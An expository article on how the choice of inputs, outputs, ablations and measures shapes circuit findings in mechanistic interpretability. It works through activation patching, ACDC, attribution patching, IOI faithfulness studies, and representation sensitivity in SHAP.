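# Choosing inputs and outputs when interpreting a neural network, and finding intermediate representations without clean layers

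## What are a network's inputs, outputs and intermediate representations?

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps, carried out by *units*, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear rule to the total. One common rule, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The result for a given input is the unit's *activation*. Most designs arrange the units in *layers*, and each layer receives its numbers from the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task, but it doesn't produce a description of what any unit in the middle is for.

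Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs from its inputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a narrow technical sense of the term, in which the research must find causal mechanisms that explain how an input becomes an output through the network's internal representations. It also describes a stricter requirement, a complete causal path from input to output, which would disqualify most early work. *Induction heads* are components that let a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking up what followed an earlier "A". Under the stricter requirement, a researcher would still have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets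 from the looked-up token to the prediction.

To interpret a network, someone has to decide what its inputs and outputs are and what counts as an intermediate representation. In ordinary software, the programmer makes these choices by naming the variables, but in a trained network the researcher makes them, and they affect what the research finds.

### The network as a graph

To trace causes through a network, researchers usually draw it as a *computational graph*, with a node for each computed value and a directed edge wherever one value feeds another. Some papers, including *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026), instead put operations at the nodes and values on the edges, which is much the same. Researchers also choose how much of the network each node covers, from a single unit to a whole layer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*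 (2024), a survey of causal methods, treats the right node size as an open question. A *circuit* is a subgraph that a researcher considers responsible for a particular behaviour. *Subnetwork* is a looser term for any part of the network that someone studies as one piece.

Many of the networks in this literature are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small conventional network that works on each position separately. A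 final step, the unembedding, converts the last vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary.

The *residual stream* is the vector that connects the blocks. Each part of a block takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and every earlier output. Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Many units share this channel. An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 units for every dimension through which they can pass information onward.

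A single number in such a vector seldom means much by itself, so researchers usually discuss *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in activation space (the space whose axes are the activations). The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. It uses the third, while acknowledging that this definition is slightly circular.

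Directions matter because a network can represent more features than it has units, a condition called *superposition*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colour. In the example, two units must store the amounts of red, green and blue. Red has the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, spaced evenly around a circle. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and the others at zero, is stored as the point $(1/3, 0)$. So is a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each, because green and blue cancel vertically and together subtract 2/3 horizontally. If at most two of red, green and blue are ever present at once, each point represents only one colour, but salmon and white, which contain all three, can't be represented.

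Training can produce such arrangements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A unit in such a layer responds to several unrelated features, so no single label fits it.

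### Ablation and activation patching

Looking at activations tells a researcher what information is present at some point in the network, but learning what the network uses requires changing something. *Ablation* removes an internal value by replacing it with zero, an average over many inputs, a value from another input, or noise, and measures how the output changes. Zero is not necessarily neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value, since nothing makes zero the resting state of a component, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that both zeros and averages push a model too far from activations it could produce.

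*Activation patching* avoids some of this by replacing an internal value with the one it takes on another input, the *contrast input*. Lincroft and colleagues explain it as three runs. The first processes the contrast input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second processes "The Colosseum is in" and gives the ordinary answer, Rome. The third processes the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one activation, at one layer and one position, with its saved Eiffel Tower value. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change it.

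The procedure also applies outside language. Cirillo and colleagues used it on a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of rain and replaced the output of the first block's feed-forward module with the output that module gives for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the classification changed to "vacuum cleaner". Replacing the output of only the second block's module, or only the third's, also changed the classification, so the experiment does not identify a single place where the network recognizes a vacuum cleaner.

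### The boundary

Each of these experiments rests on decisions that come from the researcher. Together they make up the *boundary* of the study, and there are five:

1. the input nodes, which count as the start of the computation;
2. the output nodes, which count as its result;
3. the values held fixed, such as the weights, the unvaried part of a prompt, or activations frozen during an intervention;
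4. the set of inputs tested, contrast inputs included;
5. the measure of agreement, which says how close two outputs must be to count as the same.

A researcher can study part of a network, such as layers 5 to 12, so the input nodes need not be raw pixels or tokens, and the output need not be the final prediction.

The choice of inputs can change which components an experiment finds, even when the model and the fact being studied stay the same. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) contrast a prompt about the Colosseum's location with several variants. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model tracks the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark, and swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" locates the components that select which attribute to recall.

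*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the measure, the replacement value and the reference distribution among the choices that shape a result but often go unstated. Suppose a patch halves the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" without reversing it. A researcher who counts correct answers will record no effect, while one who measures the difference between the two logits will record a large one. Similarly, a score for *faithfulness*, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole network, means little unless its author says what was compared and how.

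### Two demands on an intermediate representation

Given a boundary, an *intermediate representation* is a set of internal values that separates the input from the output, meaning that if you know these values, also knowing the input doesn't help you predict the output. The values must also be few enough or simple enough to understand as a step of the computation.

Intervention gives the first demand an exact form. Write $H(x)$ for the chosen values when the network runs on input $x$, and $Y(x;\, H \leftarrow h)$ for the output when it runs on $x$ with those values overwritten by $h$. Then $H$ separates input from output if

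$$Y\bigl(x;\ H \leftarrow H(x')\bigr) = Y(x')$$

for every pair of tested inputs, within the chosen measure of agreement. In words: run the network on $x$, transplant the values from $x'$, and the output must be the one that $x'$ would have produced, as though $x$ had no other way through. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the term complete mediation for this. Any influence that bypasses $H$ is a *direct effect*, which *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) measures as the average change in output when the input changes and the intermediate values stay as they were. That paper's own network has a direct effect of zero by construction, because its input can reach the output only through a set of concept variables. Ordinary training carries no such guarantee.

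In the graph, a *cut* is a set of nodes that every path from input to output must cross. A cut meets the first demand because the input can affect the output only through it. But the full input and the output are also cuts, and neither explains anything. This is why the values must also be internal, and why the second demand is that a person can read them.

The LessWrong user johnswentworth proposed, in what he called a rant, that researchers make it a goal in itself to find a relatively small set of variables that screens off some part of a system from everything else. He was commenting on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue that ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) published on the site. He called such a finding an "intermediate unit of progress", between having no clue and having a full mechanistic account. It lets researchers ignore other interactions without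 needing to understand how the variables arise. He wanted high precision, with 99% as a day-to-day rule and more where many bits are at stake.

Rohin Shah replied that the search for sparse circuits already had this aim and that the hard part was achieving it. To recover 99% of a model's performance, existing methods had to include a large fraction of the model. He guessed that the networks really are that messy, while johnswentworth blamed primitive methods. Nothing in the thread settles the disagreement, but if Shah is right, the two demands conflict in any large model.

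The discussion also showed that "few" is ambiguous. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations using a much larger dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any one input. Lucius Bushnaq objected that this makes the description longer, since the dictionary has more entries than the layer has units. He imagined a network that draws animals. Its first thirty layers determine what the user wants and pass on fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers. An autoencoder trained on the later layers might well find a "giraffe" feature, although those layers use only the fifty numbers. By the definition above, the fifty numbers are the intermediate representation and "giraffe" is a readable by-product.

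Another commenter, nostalgebraist, answered that a language model performs a huge number of different tasks, but only about one at a time. A list of summary numbers for all of them would be longer than the activation vector, so the model has to reuse the vector's coordinates for different tasks. If that is right, a small separating set may exist for each task but not for the whole model, and the inputs a researcher tests determine whether they find one.

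### Four bits and a clean layer

Both demands are easy to check on a network that takes four bits and computes

$$y = (x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_3 \text{ XOR } x_4).$$

XOR gives 1 when its two bits differ, and AND gives 1 when both are 1. Call the two intermediate results $a = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2$ and $b = x_3 \text{ XOR } x_4$, so that $y = a \text{ AND } b$. ReLU units can compute $y$ in three layers. For bits, $x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2$ equals $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The first hidden layer has four units, which compute the two ReLU terms for each pair of bits. The second hidden layer has two units, which add each pair's terms to give $a$ and $b$. The output unit computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when $a$ and $b$ are both 1.

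For the boundary, we take the four bits as input nodes and $y$ as the output node. We hold the weights fixed, test all sixteen inputs and require exact equality.

| $a$ | $b$ | Inputs $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0000, 0011, 1100, 1111 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0001, 0010, 1101, 1110 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0100, 0111, 1000, 1011 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | 1 |

All the inputs in a row give the same $y$. If you know that $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, you know that $y = 0$, and you learn nothing more about $y$ from being told which of the row's four inputs the network received. Patching gives the same result. If you run the network on any of the sixteen inputs and overwrite $a$ and $b$ with their values from any other input, the output is always the $y$ of that other input. One bit alone is not enough to determine $y$. For example, inputs 1000 and 1010 both give $a = 1$, but $y$ is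 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

The first hidden layer also separates input from output, as does any complete layer in a network where signals move strictly from one layer to the next. But its four units take nine joint states, and they preserve which bit of a differing pair was the 1, a detail that doesn't affect the output. The second hidden layer has four states and drops that detail. A *clean layer* is a layer that holds exactly a set like $\{a, b\}$, which contains everything about the input that the output depends on, and nothing else, in values a reader can name.

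Even here, a single patch can mislead. Suppose the studied input is 1010 ($a = b = 1$, $y = 1$) and the contrast is 1111 ($a = b = 0$, $y = 0$). Copying $a$ alone from the first run into the second leaves $y$ at 0 because $b$ is still 0, and copying $b$ alone fails for the same reason. Copying either bit the other way changes $y$ from 1 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction *denoising*, which tests whether a value is enough to restore a behaviour, and the second *noising*, which tests whether the behaviour needs that value. At an AND, noising one input at a time reveals both inputs, while denoising reveals neither. At an OR, the reverse is true. The OR case arises whenever a network has spare copies of a signal, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching one redundant carrier can flip a decision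 that no single ablation flips.

If the contrast is instead 1110, then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Since $b$ is the same in both runs, patching it has no effect in either direction, and a researcher who tested only this pair would leave it out of the circuit. If the researcher tests only inputs that end in 10, $b$ is always 1, and $a$ alone separates the input from $y$. Although the weights are the same, the intermediate representation under this boundary has one bit instead of two.

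Real networks seldom have a layer like this. Superposition mixes many features in the same units, so a whole layer may separate the input from the output even though no small set of its values does. In a transformer, the residual stream also acts as a *skip connection*, an edge that carries a value past one or more layers, so part of the signal bypasses whichever block the researcher has picked.

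## How does the choice of inputs and outputs change the circuit that is found?

Many circuit studies of language models use a small task called *indirect object identification* (IOI), usually in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the person who receives the drink. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets 79.7% of such prompts right.

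In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out, largely by hand, a circuit for the task with 26 attention heads in seven classes. An *attention head* is one of several parallel parts of a block's attention step, each with its own pattern of which earlier positions it reads from. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John", and name-mover heads copy the remaining name into the prediction. The circuit also has negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely.

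### Finding a circuit edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated part of this work with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). For IOI it runs as follows:

1. Draw the graph. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and an MLP. Through the residual stream, each component can read what any earlier one wrote, which gives about 32,000 edges.
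2. Pair each prompt with a contrast prompt, such as "Gary and Nora went to the store; Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so neither Gary nor Nora is the right answer.
3. Start at the output and work backwards. For each edge into a node, replace the value on that edge with its value from the contrast run. Only the receiving node gets the replacement, and every other node still reads the original.
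4. Measure how far the output has moved. If the change is below a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good, which means leaving it at its contrast value for the rest of the search.

The usual measure in step 4 is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree on every token $t$. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph that remains and $e$ the edge under test, ACDC removes $e$ when

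$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

averaged over the prompts. A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that tracks the model less closely.

ACDC can recover what people found by hand. On a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit from earlier manual work. But its search is greedy and never reconsiders an edge it has removed. If two edges carry copies of the same signal, the search removes whichever it tests first, because the output barely changes, and keeps the other, because removing it would now change the output much more. Which copy appears in the circuit therefore depends on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one case.

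ACDC is also slow, because testing an edge takes a separate run of the model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) puts its cost at two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which say how fast the output measure $L$ would change if each internal value moved slightly. *Edge attribution patching*, or EAP, applies this to edges. If $z_u$ is the output of component $u$, $x$ the studied input and $x'$ the contrast input, the estimated effect of patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

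$$\bigl(z_u(x') - z_u(x)\bigr)\cdot \nabla_v L(x),$$

where $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient with respect to what $v$ receives. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains. It assumes that $L$ changes along a straight line as the value moves from its original to its contrast version.

The slope at the start often mispredicts the effect of the full patch. Suppose that moving a fraction $\lambda$ of the way changes $L$ by $2\lambda - \lambda^2$. The slope at the start is 2, so EAP predicts a change of 2, but the full patch ($\lambda = 1$) changes $L$ by only 1. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found curves that bend like this. Their estimates correlated weakly with the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. EAP-IG, a refinement,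 averages the slope at several points along the way. In the example, the slopes at $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 0.75$ are 1.5 and 0.5, which average to the correct answer, 1.

### The output measure

Wang and colleagues mostly used the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", but step 4 could use a different measure, such as the probability of "Mary". These measures can rank the same components differently. As an example, we use an invented model with three possible next tokens and two components, A and B, which we patch one at a time.

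| | P(Mary) | P(John) | P(them) | Fall in logit difference | Fall in P(Mary) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| A patched | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.86 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| B patched | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The logit difference equals the logarithm of P(Mary)/P(John). Patching B leaves that ratio at 8, so only A matters by this measure. By probability and by KL divergence, B matters more than A. With a KL threshold of 0.3, ACDC would keep B and discard A.

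A helps the model choose between the two names, while B makes it produce a name at all. Both contribute to the answer "Mary". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that a head like B, which raises the logits of all names, should not count as part of the IOI circuit. They recommend the logit difference partly because it cancels out the effect of such heads. This measure suits the question of how the model tells the two people apart, but it misses heads like B, which also help explain how the model completes the sentence.

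Their other objection to probability is that it can't go below zero. They ran GPT-2 small on contrast prompts, restored one head at a time to its original value, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The original answer's probability averaged only 0.03 in the contrast runs, so restoring a head that suppresses the answer could lower that average by at most 0.03. The cutoff was about −0.027. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022 and was not detected, although it was detected using either logit difference or KL divergence. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the average probability fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head could be detected using probability, though both still could using logit difference.

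The search rule matters here as well as the measure. Zhang and Nanda found the negative heads with logit difference because they looked for large effects in either direction. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did not recover these heads when it optimised for the same measure. ACDC keeps edges whose removal does harm, and removing a negative head increases the logit difference. With KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the full model's output, ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds.

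### What the contrast input hides

Patching a component has no effect if its activation is the same on both prompts, as with the bit $b$ in the four-bit network, so ACDC removes the component's edges however much the model depends on them. A circuit can therefore contain only what differs between the two prompts. The Mary and Gary prompts above share a sentence pattern, a verb and a final "to", which all indicate that a person's name should come next. ACDC leaves out components that process only these shared cues.

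Even when only names are changed, the circuit found depends on which names they are. Zhang and Nanda first replaced only the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer became "John". Using logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence and left the second "John" alone, they detected all three name movers with almost every variant of the method. They attribute this to the two changes tracing different information. Replacing the repeated name changes which of the two people is the answer, while replacing the opening names changes who those people are, and so reveals where the model handles the names themselves.

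A contrast can also disturb more than the researcher intends. Some studies add random noise to a word's embedding instead of swapping the word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods by patching MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, on prompts about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, but the peak nearly vanished when they swapped words. Across settings, the peaks were two to five times higher with noise.

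On IOI, Zhang and Nanda could see part of the reason. Name movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a word swap they attend similarly to the new correct name, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (a normalised score of 1.04) but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping words wherever possible. They don't go as far as calling the noise results illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, swaps gave the sharper peaks.

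### Scoring a circuit under different ablations

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with their averages over prompts containing three different names. They divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's and got 87%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong one.

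Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. They identify six choices in any such test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to substitute
- at which token positions
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything else

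No two of the seven earlier studies compared made all six choices alike. Ablating edges instead of nodes substantially raised the score on indirect object identification (IOI). Substituting values from single contrast prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

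A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. When Miller and colleagues averaged percentages over the IOI prompts, the scores rose substantially. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit and the model can disagree on many prompts even when the average is near 100%.

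To test whether a correct circuit exists at all, researchers used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One program computes, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in this model uses the position of each token. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing this information with its value from another string has no effect, and the edge that carries it is dropped from the circuit. If the information is replaced with zeros instead, it is lost, so the edge becomes essential.

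Conmy and colleagues tested search methods that substitute values from other inputs, but scored them against a circuit found with zero ablation, and all of the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods they tried recovered the reference circuit perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher specifies the ablation and the measure. For IOI, they suggest replacing values with zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name, and with averages if it should cover only the choice between names.

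### Different edges, same computation

Changing the inputs can also change the circuit that is found even when the model is doing nothing different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task, the search method and the measure fixed and varied only how common the words were. In the copying task, the model sees five unrelated words followed by a sixth, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and it must produce the sixth. The study divided the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. It ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five models from Pythia, an open family of language models, which produced 75 circuits. The models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

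The circuits seemed to show separate mechanisms for rare and common words. The researchers compared circuits by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The gap was small (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model) but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently bigger.

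Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition to the edges common to all five. If these extra edges did something special for rare words, they should help most on rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern *phantom specialisation* because the circuits look specialised, but their differences don't correspond to different computations.

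They attribute this to redundancy and greedy pruning. When several routes carry the same signal, a slight change in the inputs can change which one survives pruning. Repeating the search on new samples from a single band had a similar effect. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs. Yet across the five models, circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data.

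The tests' ability to detect real specialisation was checked on small transformers trained to follow two rules, copying from the prompt under one cue and recalling a memorised pair under another. Ablation had already shown that the models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

The result is less clear for whole circuits than for the extra edges. In the largest model, circuits found on common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones, while circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not systematically larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of five models. This supports their explanation, but a common-word circuit still cannot fully replace a rare-word one. The tests could also miss very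 small differences in accuracy, and they did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

Much earlier work would have missed the pattern because it used a more lenient test, which left all of a head's outgoing edges intact if the circuit included any one of them. The lenient test raised the common core's measured accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. When a circuit is defined by particular edges, the test needs to keep only those edges intact.

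### 15,840 analyses of one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August, Mahale (2026) varied all of these choices together. He was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. A circuit could supply that description, but it would be of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would write an incompatible one.

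He again used GPT-2 small and IOI, and varied seven things: the objective that guides the search, the ablation, the contrast prompts, the output measure, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and he registered the plan before the main run. One of the search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or *specifications*. In 8,279 of them no circuit passed the threshold rule, so 7,561 produced a result.

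A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim with two parts. One part said whether early, middle or late layers dominate, and the other said whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give claim $c$, the chance that two specifications give different claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Mahale found $F = 73.2\%$. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges.

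Fixing one choice still left most pairs in disagreement. The output measure had the largest effect, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when it was fixed. The figure was 70.1% with the ablation fixed and 73.1% with the random sample fixed, so the disagreement has little to do with which prompts the analyst drew.

Circuit size accounts for much of the headline figure. The threshold rule produced circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges, and those two extremes were the most common sizes. By the counts in Mahale's paper, about 18% of all pairs consist of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one. Their overlap can't exceed 0.1%, even if the large circuit contains the entire small one. Mahale acknowledges this problem and reports that claims differed on 27.5% of pairs when he compared only circuits of equal size, and on 27.1% when he also dropped size from the claim.

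By that last figure, two analysts with equally large circuits would still name different parts of the model more than a quarter of the time. The figure is an average across circuit sizes. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more all led to the same claim, but at each smaller size the full claims differed on 34–58% of pairs.

The discovered circuits carry information. At a fixed size, they were more stable than random sets of edges, which led to different claims on 42.3% of pairs. This advantage comes from circuits of 200 edges or fewer. In larger circuits, random edges are spread so evenly over the model that they nearly always lead to the same claim.

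Mahale also considered whether his circuits might be phantoms in Bayat Makou's sense, meaning that they have different edges but the same behaviour. He compared which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, about what chance would produce given how often each was right. Their *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. He concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

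That conclusion is premature for Mahale's smallest circuits, which make up a third of the sample. They were right on only about half the prompts, so many of these comparisons involve circuits that barely perform the task. The circuits Bayat Makou and colleagues used recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for Mahale's large circuits. That result is harder to dismiss, although circuits that are right 95% of the time make few errors to compare.

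About half of the remaining results also come from a single output measure, because the threshold rule rejected almost no circuits under that measure and 63–78% under the other three. The study tested only one model on one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it when he published.

### Which disagreements does the boundary explain?

One reply is that analysts who choose different boundaries are answering different questions, so they don't really disagree. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into its definition of an accurate interpretation, which applies only with respect to a chosen way of dividing the model and a chosen distribution of inputs, and up to a stated error rate. Under this definition, two interpretations that differ in either choice can both be accurate.

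The reply works well for several of the cases above. The position edge in the compiled model belongs in the circuit only if working with positions is part of the task. A head that raises the score of every name helps explain why the model outputs a name, but not why it outputs "Mary". Changing the repeated name and changing the opening names reveal different heads because they vary different information. In each case, someone who knew the two boundaries could have predicted how the circuits would differ, and the two circuits together tell us more than either alone.

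The choice of inputs and outputs doesn't explain every disagreement about a circuit. EAP and exact patching can score edges differently even with the same prompts, contrast and measure, because EAP's straight-line approximation is poor. Results can also be misleading because a test keeps edges that aren't part of the proposed circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search with inputs from the same band, most edges still changed. Even when the inputs and outputs are fully specified, several circuits may reproduce the behaviour equally well.

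Phantom specialisation raises the opposite problem. The boundaries did differ, since one circuit came from rare words and the other from common ones. The transfer tests indicate that the answer was much the same for both, although under the reply the two circuits would count as answers to different questions. A difference in boundary is therefore not enough to explain a difference in circuits, and each circuit also has to be run on the other's inputs.

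Mahale's specifications mix both kinds of disagreement. Some of his options, such as the output measure and the contrast prompts, change the question, but the random sample of prompts does not. Because his published comparison fixes one choice at a time, it doesn't show how often two analysts would still contradict each other if they agreed on the measure, the contrast and the ablation together. If that rate were low, the reply would explain most of his result. If it stayed near 27%, readers would have little reason to trust the circuit even if the analyst reported the boundary in full.

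## What changes when the input is transformed or encoded?

Describing the inputs with different numbers can change an explanation even when the network and the test inputs stay the same. A sound clip, for example, can be a list of air pressures or a list of frequency components. You can compute either list exactly from the other, so the recoding is *invertible* and loses no information. But an explanation assigns importance to the individual numbers, which differ between the two lists.

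### One function, three descriptions

Take the function $f = x_1 - x_2$ at the point $(3, 1)$, where it equals 2. If a variable's contribution is its coefficient times its value, $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes −1. Now describe the same point by its half-sum $s = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and its half-difference $d = (x_1 - x_2)/2$, which are 2 and 1. Since $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = s - d$,

$$f = (s + d) - (s - d) = 2d.$$

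The half-sum contributes 0 and the half-difference contributes 2. The function and the total are the same as before, but the original two variables had contributions with opposite signs, and now the half-difference accounts for the whole total.

| Variables | Values | Formula for $f$ | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,\ x_2$ | 3, 1 | $x_1 - x_2$ | 3, −1 | 2 |
| $s,\ d$ | 2, 1 | $2d$ | 0, 2 | 2 |
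| $x_1,\ u = x_1 - x_2$ | 3, 2 | $u$ | 0, 2 | 2 |

The last row keeps $x_1$ but replaces $x_2$ with $u$. The value of $x_1$ is still 3, but its contribution drops from 3 to 0. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the difference if $x_2$ stays at 1, but if $u$ stays at 2, $x_2$ must become −2 and the difference stays the same. A variable's contribution therefore depends on what the researcher holds fixed, including the other variables in the description.

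Something similar happens with real data. The widely used tool SHAP estimates how much each feature adds to a model's output, averaged over all the sets of other features it could join. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income classifier fixed and changed only how they recorded age. For one person, SHAP gave exact age a weight of 0.99 and ranked it first. When they sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, the weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth. A lender could group ages this way to hide how much its model relies on age.

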